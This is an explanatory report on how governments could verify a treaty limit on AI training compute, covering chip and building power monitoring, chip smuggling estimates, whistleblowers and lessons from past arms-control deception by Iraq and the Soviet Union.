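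A verifier might not need a probe on every chip. If reaching the limit within a year took roughly 4,000 of the site's 15,000 chips, probes on ten randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of covering at least one of those 4,000. This works only if the operator can't tell which chips have probes, since it could otherwise keep the secret work off them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would need continuous monitoring on site.

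### One meter for the whole building

Inspectors may never get close to the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (October 2026) asked what a meter on the building's main supply could detect. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power demand rises and falls with them. The rhythm's speed drifts, for instance when one slow chip holds up the others, so a test for a single fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

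Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices and measured how strongly each frequency stood out in each slice. A program then looks for the sequence of frequencies, one per slice, with the highest score:

**score = (sum of how strongly each frequency stands out − penalties for jumping between frequencies) ÷ number of slices**

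A training run that drifts slowly scores high because its rhythm stays strong and the jumps are small. Inference also fluctuates, but its strongest frequencies are scattered, so the penalties add up. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, even with strong drift, when the threshold was set so that 1% of honest five-minute periods caused a false alarm. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over a full second, detection dropped to 32%. A meter that records only hourly or monthly totals would be useless for this.

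A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at a site whose use was reported honestly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's periods into one verdict, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

They then tested eight techniques an operator could use to hide training. The method still detected at least 95% of the training in 43 of the 46 settings of these techniques. The most effective disguise, which they tested separately, hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. Combining the results over a whole day still caught 87% of such runs. This test would probably have missed most of the remaining 13% however long the verifier watched.

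That disguise made the training less effective, though it did not slow the chips down. In a trial on one chip, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. To match an undisguised run of 10²⁶ operations, the operator would need about 1.9 × 10²⁶, which would occupy the 15,000 chips for more than six months at 40% utilisation. But the model in the trial had 30 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has more than 20,000 times as many. Nobody knows whether a leading model would need a similar proportion of extra computing.

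A rate of 87% would exceed the three in four that the rival needed in the earlier penalty example, if real sites behaved like the simulated ones. They might, since the training part of the simulation uses parameters from published measurements of data centres and chips. But Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings, and the companies that own large sites keep their power data private.

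A real building would also contain other sources of rhythm. Bulk inference jobs and servers that only process customers' questions may repeat the same steps at regular intervals. In one of the chips Kimpson and colleagues measured, an A100, the chip's own power management caused a slow oscillation. If the agreement permits small training runs, those would show up too. The verifier could list the legitimate sources of rhythm at each site and set the threshold from recordings made when nobody was training there, but it would have to confirm for itself that no training was under way.

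Equipment that smooths a site's power demand is another unknown. Owners may install it to protect the electricity grid. The simulation did not include any that flattens the load completely. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between that equipment and the chips. With either meter, the verifier has to trust that nobody has tampered with it and that all of the chips' power passes through it.

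### How much computing a power meter can rule out

To check a limit on training, a verifier needs to measure how much computation the training used as well as detect that it took place. If a site declares a permitted run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a meter that only detects training confirms what the site has already declared. The verifier also needs to know whether the site used its electricity to run another 10²⁶ operations that it didn't declare.

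In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues show why that is difficult. An operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them and the voltage, and an outside meter records none of these. The same electricity bill is therefore compatible with different amounts of work. If the declared work really ran, the most that could be hidden behind it is:

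**hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation**

In an invented example that ignores the overhead, each declared operation might use between 8 and 10 units of energy, and a hidden one could use as little as 5. The operator could then hide extra work equal to up to 40% of the declared work. If the verifier learned that each declared operation used between 9.5 and 10 units, this limit would fall to 10%. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

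Kimpson and colleagues measured the ranges on NVIDIA A100 chips and expressed the result as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, the power readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. This bound combines several assumptions that favour the cheater and may not be possible together, but in a test on real chips they hid 41%. When the verifier could impose the most restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the observed conditions to measure its actual power use, the figure fell to 5.9%.

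The 15,000 chips could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at their full 16-bit speed. If the A100 percentages held for them, 41% of that would be 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for a forbidden run. At 5.9%, the hidden work would be at most 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit. But five such sites could together hide about 1.4 × 10²⁶, so a developer who could spread one run over all of them might still exceed the limit. Checking reported use therefore requires both power readings and the re-running of records.

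### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid

Every result so far comes from a single chip, a group of at most eight chips, or a simulation. No published experiment in this field has checked a full data centre whose operator was trying to cheat. The pilots at two companies are a step towards such a test.

Amodo, which also provided the H200 for Gargiulo and Kulp, is building a system that re-runs work on a rack of H200s. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers that tolerates small numerical differences. The firm is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping chips' memory, so one rack may eventually use several of the methods above.

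Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is better than having a company test its own product, because the attackers have no reason to stop early. But in its account, Amodo does not say which government funds the team. A red team funded by the US government would help persuade American officials, but China might want its own engineers to attack the same equipment.

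Amodo describes both projects in its own post, which gives no detection rates, costs or failures for either. The post explains what the two companies are building, but a government could not yet use it to decide how much to rely on the equipment. The government would need to know how often each system raises false alarms on ordinary customer traffic, how much it slows the chips, and what the red team got past it. Moving from a rack to 15,000 chips would also involve thousands of cables, frequent breakdowns and many jobs at once.

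### How the methods compare

| Method | Evidence it gives | What the verifier must trust | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running records | Whether a declared run took place as described | The cluster that repeats the work, and hashes received in time | No proven protocol for large training runs; Amodo is building a pilot |
| Certificates and counters on the chip | Which code and data ran, and how many operations | The chip's designer, manufacturer and firmware | Basic features on sale; versions fit for a treaty are years away |
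| Network gateway | Whether declared work explains the traffic in and out | That nothing leaves the building by another route | A design, with parts that exist elsewhere |
| Chip telemetry | Whether a chip is training | The chip's sensors and the software that reports them | Tested on up to eight chips; most useful to cloud companies |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Whether a chip is training | That the probe stays in place and the operator can't work around it | Tested on one H200 |
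| Power meter for the building | Whether a large run is under way, and a loose ceiling on total work | That all power passes through the meter, and that the verifier knows what normal use looks like | Training detection only simulated; energy ranges measured on A100s |

A government that had to start checking in January 2027 would mostly depend on simpler tools. Ansari rates three as ready for use now: site visits, cloud companies' billing records, and power readings that show roughly how much computing a building is doing. All three work best when the operator cooperates.

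Installing meters now would still make sense, even though the methods for interpreting their readings are unproven, because a chip's activity can't be recovered later if nobody recorded it. If the verifier stores a year of power readings and network hashes under its own control, it can reanalyse them in 2028 with a better detector. An operator considering cheating in 2027 would then have to evade future detection methods as well as current ones.

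## Searching for undeclared data centres and projects

Meters and probes at declared data centres cannot detect undeclared ones. To find those, the state checking the declaration needs evidence that does not depend on it, such as satellite images, electricity data, chip sales or an engineer who is willing to talk. Most of this evidence is weaker for smaller sites.

### How large a hidden site would be

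The table uses the earlier figures for an H100: 700 watts per chip, multiplied by 1.82 for the supporting hardware, and 40% utilisation.

| H100 chips | Power before cooling | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kilowatts | About 500 years |
| 760 | 1 megawatt | About 5 years |
| 4,000 | 5 megawatts | About a year |
| 15,000 | 19 megawatts | About 96 days |
| 100,000 | 127 megawatts | About two weeks |

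*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s somewhat higher, at about 150 megawatts. The leading companies' sites are larger. xAI's Colossus One had 220,000 to 230,000 H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. That works out at about 290 megawatts before cooling. The target for its successor, Colossus 2, is 1.2 million newer chips.

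To match such a site in secret, a state would have to hide a very large building and its power supply. But 5 megawatts of power for a year would be enough to break the limit of 10²⁶ operations.

### Satellites and the power supply

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre, enough to identify specialised cooling units and equipment being moved. They consider infrared images particularly promising because chips give off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. However, factories also give off heat. A warm building with rows of cooling units may well be full of servers, but they could be storing videos or processing bank payments rather than running AI.

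A state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground or releasing its heat into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centres are a less likely way to evade an agreement than sites on land that are underground or disguised as industrial facilities, but they do not rule out underwater ones.

Wasil and colleagues do not say how small a site satellites could detect. A 130-megawatt site on open land, with its own substation, would be hard to miss, but a 5-megawatt hall on an industrial estate might look like any other building to an analyst with no prior reason to examine it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement, most useful for choosing places to inspect.

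A state could also look for unexplained electricity use in a rival country. It might steal data from the grid operator or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. Economists have similarly used gaps between China's reported growth and its energy consumption to suggest that the growth figures were exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. A new factory could explain the same rise in demand, and a data centre inside a power plant could draw its electricity without using the public grid.

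Electricity data is more useful for testing a specific claim. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China, in a case where a Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that running those servers would have required more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. That is a good reason to doubt that the servers were running in Thailand, although some could have been in storage.

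### Suppliers, payments and intercepted messages

Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest examining what the suppliers of those components publish or disclose in private. An order for enough cooling equipment and transformers for 130 megawatts would be conspicuous, but the equipment for 5 megawatts could pass as part of an ordinary company's orders, and most of it would also suit a data centre not used for AI.

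Payments can reveal who is behind a purchase. At the earlier price of $30,000 each, 4,000 H100s cost $120 million. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusual purchases like this and that governments compare them with customs records. But legitimate cloud companies also make large purchases, and shell companies can conceal the real buyer. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents indicate that the developer Moonshot AI rents banned NVIDIA servers owned by a drone distributor, which had acquired them from a firm owned by an internet alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. Smaller purchases are harder to notice, since eight chips cost about $240,000. A ministry could pay for a larger purchase from a secret budget.

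Intercepted messages can reveal what a site's chips are for, which satellites cannot. Whether interception works depends less on the size of the site than on whether its staff use phones and networks that the monitoring state can penetrate. But an engineer's message about a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations may describe a proposal that the ministry later rejects, and a government that suspects it is being overheard can plant false messages.

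Intelligence is also difficult to share, and Baker and colleagues note that other countries would struggle to check it, although the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. They suggest that a third country without strong intelligence services could rely on Washington and Beijing to watch each other. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its national technical means of verification and forbade the other to interfere. An agreement on AI could copy those provisions.

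### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hope to spot secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a developer that learns to train across many small sites no longer needs a large building. The method is a balance:

**unexplained chips = chips made at home + chips imported − chips located**

Chips that the owner has exported or scrapped count as located if the records are convincing. The result shows how many chips are missing, but not where they are or what they are being used for.

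Grunewald gives figures for such a balance in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips between 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000, which left 50,000 unexplained. If these had been H100s working together in one place, they could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

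NVIDIA later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. However, two of the eight data-centre operators that NVIDIA said it had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. So the parties disagree about what the visits found, even though the case involved one known buyer and the manufacturer knew exactly what it had sold.

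An auditor can also mistakenly count chips that are not there, and the balance would then show nothing missing. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed auditors substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them, according to Tom's Hardware.

Domestic production adds more uncertainty. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, a leading Chinese chip maker, could process 60,000 wafers a month with its advanced technology in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In the report's baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend AI chips need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month. An outsider can estimate a factory's capacity, but has to guess how much of it goes to AI chips and how many of those chips work. Beijing can estimate the number of American chips more easily, because NVIDIA publishes its revenue. Epoch AI uses company revenue to estimate how many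 chips of each type NVIDIA has sold.

A balance for a whole country would have to be extremely accurate to reveal a secret run. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had computing power equal to roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. A secret run needs about 4,000 H100s for a year, or 0.2% of that total, so a 5% error in the count would conceal 100,000 chips, enough for 25 such runs. The same percentage error also conceals more each year, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

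One remedy is to have each chip report its location. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that answers signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server that sent the signal. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer from elsewhere. The method also requires new chips or an extra processor beside old ones, so it would not locate chips that have already disappeared. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly see such checks as a good way to enforce export controls.

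### What smuggling estimates can establish

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but people have smuggled many in anyway. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 have the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power.

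The estimate combines two methods:

1. The first starts with chips that indictments and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected.
2. The second starts with the black market in China, and multiplies the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year.

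The two methods give fairly close central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about what remains hidden. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power. At 10%, the true total would be ten times the detected amount, and at 80% it would be 1.25 times. The central assumption of 25% is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Megaspeed's missing chips also account for about two-fifths of the allegations in the first method. If NVIDIA did find them, the direct evidence is much weaker, although the model already includes the possibility that none reached China.

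Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling but doesn't establish the amount. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might goods that only passed through Malaysia or differences in how customs officers classified them. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces and estimated that they implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips that don't exist.

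At the high end, Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis puts the restricted NVIDIA hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is equivalent to about 2.1 million H200s if the figure covers only the chips, or about 1.2 million if it includes supporting hardware, using the earlier factor of 1.82.

Searches of official records find far less. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace three routes: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and importers with opaque ownership. Tom's Hardware reports that the study found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, on the university route, in purchases between July 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). The study counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. It comes from C4ADS, a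 non-profit funded mostly by the US government, so Beijing may distrust its findings even where the documents are Chinese.

China could declare every smuggled chip to Washington and still keep to a limit on training. But the declaration would expose the smugglers and probably cut off the supply, so Beijing would have a reason to leave those chips out even if nobody was using them for a forbidden run. Beijing also may not know where all of them are. To get a complete list, the two governments might first have to agree that Washington would not use it to prosecute the suppliers.

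### Computing rented in third countries

A Chinese company can train a model on chips outside China. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A satellite could photograph a data centre in Malaysia without revealing who was using it, and an accounting of the chips inside China would omit it.

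On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency behind the abandoned American reporting rule, released a rule on this kind of access. The bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau's earlier guidance had treated renting computing power as a service outside export controls.

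The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".
- Data centres linked to each other count as one.
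- Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. With publication scheduled for 19 November, that deadline falls in mid-February 2027.
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 chips. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a fifth of the limit in the running example. To exceed that limit in a year, a company would therefore need six data centres just below the threshold, and it would have to split the training across them without the bureau noticing that they were linked.

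The US licensing rule on remote access to computing power should help verification mainly by creating records. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that Washington could not know how China uses computing power without such checks. But suppliers rely on the data centres for the answers, and a customer may hide behind an intermediary. The rule also covers intermediaries, but that helps only if someone identifies them.

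Beijing gains much less, because the records go to Washington and mostly concern Chinese customers. However, American companies can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if someone files monthly reports of the chips' destination, type and quantity, and China would need those figures to count American computing abroad. Malaysia could become another source. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the country's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

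### People who know about the project

Aaron Scher's paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on certain AI research. Eight of them are meant to deal with covert projects, and most of these depend on people. Many would also work for a limit on training:

- **Whistleblowers** could use secure, anonymous channels and receive rewards. Scher's model is the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
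- **Interviews** could bring out contradictions between colleagues. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff.
- **Intelligence agencies** could watch the people and organisations most capable of a secret project, and search for ones they don't yet know.
- **Search warrants** from an international body could give access to computers and files, where researchers usually leave notes.
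- **Sting operations** could offer researchers a place in a fake secret project, or ask chip owners to rent to one.
- **Lie detectors** could prompt further questions, though scientists have not established that they are reliable.

The last of the eight is an order from national leaders forbidding anyone to join a secret project, even if a superior demands it. Scher does not count this as verification, but it would give an employee some grounds to refuse. For declared organisations, the catalogue includes resident auditors and statements of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. Scher accepts that such statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

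He expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Their success depends on how many people know about a project rather than how much electricity the site uses. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 report names 287 contributors and Meta's Llama 3 report names 529. These counts probably leave out many others who might notice something, such as builders and maintenance staff.

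Interviews and tips that suggest a hidden project may also have innocent explanations. Two engineers may contradict each other because one has a poor memory, or because both are protecting a military secret that the agreement allows. An informant may report a large cluster without knowing that the government declared it months ago. Other informants may invent a story for the reward.

### Whistleblowing in a state that punishes it

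Suppose each of 287 people on a secret project has a 1% chance of telling the verifier about it within a year, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one does is about 94%. If the threat of prison reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that at least one tells falls to about 25%. If the state also limits the project to 30 carefully chosen people, it falls to 3%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a state can suppress this evidence by frightening its staff or employing fewer people.

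Automation could have the same effect as a smaller team. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, builders and maintenance staff even if AI systems do all the engineering, but there would be fewer of them and they would be easier to watch.

To report a secret project, an employee in such a state would first have to know that the work is forbidden, and someone at a secret site may never see what the government declared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their employer's claims in confidence, but a cheating state would be very unlikely to show them to people at the hidden site. The employee would then need to reach the verifier without being noticed. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could block contact physically or digitally, and propose regular meetings in person as a partial remedy. These meetings would only cover staff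 on a declared list, so they would miss people whose existence the state conceals.

Supervising interviews is another problem. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee her interview to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. But if that country punishes disclosure, the official in the room could be the person she most fears. Scher also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would help only if they could all leave the country.

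The United States has the same problem. If an American engineer told Beijing about a classified federal project, the United States would treat it as espionage, even if its laws protect employees who report to domestic regulators. To make such reports lawful, both countries would have to exempt disclosures to the agreed verifier from their secrecy laws. If either refused, the verifier would depend mostly on spies, foreign suppliers, and people who had already left that country.

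The rival can still learn something when nobody comes forward, but how much depends on the country. Suppose the rival starts out 50% confident that the other state is honest, and an honest state never produces a report. If a secret project would have a 94% chance of producing a whistleblower within a year, a year without one should raise that confidence to about 95%. If the chance is only 25%, confidence should rise to just 57%. In a state that punishes whistleblowers, someone would still sometimes come forward, and a single credible report could be decisive, but the absence of reports would be very weak evidence of honesty.

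### Research too small to find

Research on better training methods is the hardest work to detect. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them were developed with less computing capacity than that of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

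Such experiments would use about a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation limit, so they would not break it. But they could lead to better methods that let a state get more out of a training run below the limit. If the two governments also banned research into better methods, neither could be confident that the other had stopped.

Developers say that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret laboratory would need more chips to find out which of its ideas are worth using, which would make it somewhat easier to find. Scher also proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. A state could then develop an idea on eight hidden chips, but it would risk exposure when it used the idea in a large declared run. The review would not catch a state that also had a hidden cluster large enough for the final training.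 Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, because a state could use them to test research ideas and run AI models that do research themselves, all without monitoring.

### Combining the channels

Suppose that satellites, chip records, intercepted messages and human sources each have a 30% chance of revealing a particular hidden project within a year. If they are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely, the combined chance is:

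**1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ ≈ 76%**

That is just above the three in four that the rival needed in the earlier penalty example. But a project with few chips also tends to use less power, buy less equipment and employ fewer people, so if one channel misses it, the others are more likely to miss it too.

Suppose that half of all secret projects are well hidden, with a 10% chance of detection by each of four channels, and half are careless, with a 50% chance. Each channel detects 30% of projects on average. Together, the four detect about 94% of the careless projects but only 34% of the well-hidden ones, or 64% overall. If every project had a 30% chance of detection by each channel, the combined rate would be 76%. A government that knows what the channels miss will hide its projects well, so its rival should plan for a figure closer to 34% than to 76%.

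Dependence between detection channels sometimes helps the verifier. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that builds underground to avoid satellites will probably need more money and more accomplices, any of whom might reveal the project. Evidence from one channel can also narrow the search in another. If the chip balance shows that 50,000 chips disappeared after reaching a certain port, satellite analysts can concentrate on the region around it.

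More channels also bring more false alarms. If the four channels are independent and each wrongly points to a secret project in an honest state 10% of the time, at least one will do so about 34% of the time. The rival could wait until two channels agree before treating a site as suspicious. False alarms would then fall to about 5%, but the chance of detecting a real project would also fall, from 76% to about 35%.

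## How a report can help a deceiver

Searching a whole country for hidden chips is slow and produces false alarms, so a verifier will want to start from what the other state has declared. But a declaration may also help a state that means to cheat. The argument runs as follows:

1. A report directs the verifier's attention. Inspectors who spend their days at declared sites have less time for the rest of the country.
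2. True details earn trust for false ones. A verifier that finds 99 entries accurate is inclined to accept the hundredth.
3. A deceiver learns from the verifier's questions. Each question shows what the verifier knows, and the state can then admit that much and no more.
4. A state that means to cheat is therefore better off filing a detailed report than saying nothing.

The first three steps are claims about how inspectors and governments behave, so researchers can test them against past arms agreements. The fourth also depends on what would have happened if the state had said nothing.

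### Inspectors in the wrong buildings

As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. In 1981, four months after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, a senior Iraqi physicist reportedly persuaded Saddam Hussein that the country could stay in the treaty and secretly build a bomb without serious difficulty. This account comes from *Deception Activities*, a Federation of American Scientists page that draws heavily on UN reports. The secret programme eventually employed more than 20,000 people.

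Throughout this time, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992) writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Demetrius Perricos led the first inspection after the Gulf War. In an interview for PNNL, an American national laboratory, he recalled that the earlier inspectors had gone under heavy escort to only two or three facilities there. Much of the secret work went on in other buildings at the centre.

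This supports the first premise, though the inspectors had little choice about where to look. As the Washington Institute points out, their agreement with Iraq covered only whether declared material stayed in peaceful use, so Iraq's declaration limited the search as well as drawing attention to certain buildings. Governments that did not depend on the declaration knew more. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that Western intelligence had followed Iraq's purchases for uranium centrifuges for years. The United States, unlike the IAEA, also knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim produced uranium concentrate. But intelligence agencies had gaps in their knowledge too, including the main plant for another enrichment method, at Tarmiya, which had no security fence and drew its power through a buried cable from a substation several kilometres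 away.

The inspectors' timetable helped Iraq as well. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all their highly enriched uranium after the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. Visits were about six months apart, so the next one would have come too late.

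A list of declared sites can help or hurt a verifier, depending on how the verifier uses it. Suppose, in a hypothetical country, that 100 buildings could each hold 4,000 chips, the state declares five of them, and one of the other 95 contains a secret project. A verifier with 20 visits a year and no list has a 20% chance of reaching the right building. If it uses the list only to rule out the five declared buildings, its chance rises to 21%. If it spends 15 of its visits going back to the declared sites, its chance falls to 5%. One visit to a declared site cancels the list's advantage, and every further one leaves the verifier worse off than it would be with no list.

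A verifier with no other information may have to rely on the declaration to decide where to look. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, two weapons inspectors visited about 20 facilities. They noticed that nothing declared was more than about 100 kilometres from the capital, but no government had briefed them, so they had no grounds for looking anywhere else. Kelley, one of the two, reports that Libya's short declaration was largely true, but the inspectors would have had difficulty finding out if it had not been.

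### True details as cover

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its banned weapons so that inspectors could destroy them. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body called UNSCOM handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons. In April 1991, Iraq decided to hand over part of its missile force and hide the rest. By UNSCOM's later count, Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept 85. The declared missiles were real, and counting them could not have revealed the others.

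The nuclear inspectors met a similar mixture in May 1991. Iraqi staff at Tuwaitha helped them find and measure most of the uranium that the IAEA had known about before the war. Elsewhere on the site, the inspectors found burned records, buildings stripped of equipment, and debris that someone seemed to have scattered to hide traces of earlier work. They accepted the help but became more suspicious. Later that year, Iraq admitted to a centrifuge programme but claimed it had been at Tuwaitha. An IAEA report records that it had been in Rashdiya, a Baghdad suburb, as the agency had long believed. In both cases, the true part of the story failed to make the false part convincing.

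The Soviet Union used real medical work as cover for its biological weapons programme. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a massive expansion of the programme at the time of the signing. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines at some forty facilities. Its staff divided their time roughly equally between new weapons and work on cures and antidotes, according to FAS's *Biopreparat*, so a foreign visitor could have seen much real medical research. Most of what outsiders now know came from scientists and administrators who defected or later described their work, according to a National Defense University paper. The first major defector left in 1989, some 16 years after Biopreparat was founded.

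The convention provided for no inspectors, so this case cannot show that a report misled them. But in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered its end, and Russia described its past work in a declaration to the convention's other members. American and British officials considered the declaration incomplete. The encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who conclude that Yeltsin's order "was, however, not obeyed". If they are right, Yeltsin may have been sincere while the officials who knew the most kept working. Russia says it has no stockpile and does no illegal work, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

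Germany used a simpler method in the 1930s. Under its naval agreements with Britain, it reported that its new battleship Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons, the treaty limit. The finished ship displaced almost 42,000 tons, so the report understated the true figure by about a sixth. The ship, its guns and the shipyard all existed as reported, and the Admiralty largely accepted the figure because it couldn't weigh the ship. If a company understated a training run by the same proportion, its figure would be well within the factor of two that Erben and colleagues consider normal between honest estimates.

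These cases support the second premise when a verifier treats the accuracy of the listed entries as evidence about what the list omits. A state that lies only by omission submits only true entries, as an honest state does, so by Bayes' rule even a thousand accurate entries should not change the verifier's estimate of whether the list is complete. Random checks do help against a state that falsifies entries, as they do with training records, but the verifier needs a way to recognise a false entry.

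### What questions give away

Iraq's declarations from the 1990s are the best test of the third premise, because Iraq issued so many. The dates below come from Thorne and FAS.

| Date | What the inspectors had | What Iraq then said |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Records of the sites declared before the war | First that it had no weapons-usable material, then a list of 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the plant at Al Qaim |
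| June–July 1991 | Photographs of nearly 100 lorries carrying enrichment equipment | Three methods of enrichment, and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium |
| September–October 1991 | Documents on bomb design from offices in Baghdad | Research on nuclear weapons, and a site built to serve it |
| By July 1995 | Evidence of a biological weapons programme | An offensive biological programme |
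| August 1995 | The defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons industry | More than half a million pages of documents, left for inspectors on a chicken farm |

Kelley writes that Iraq volunteered nothing about its weapons facilities and acknowledged them over several years, as inspections revealed them beyond doubt. In 1998, UNSCOM presented evidence that Iraq was still changing its declarations to match the commission's findings.

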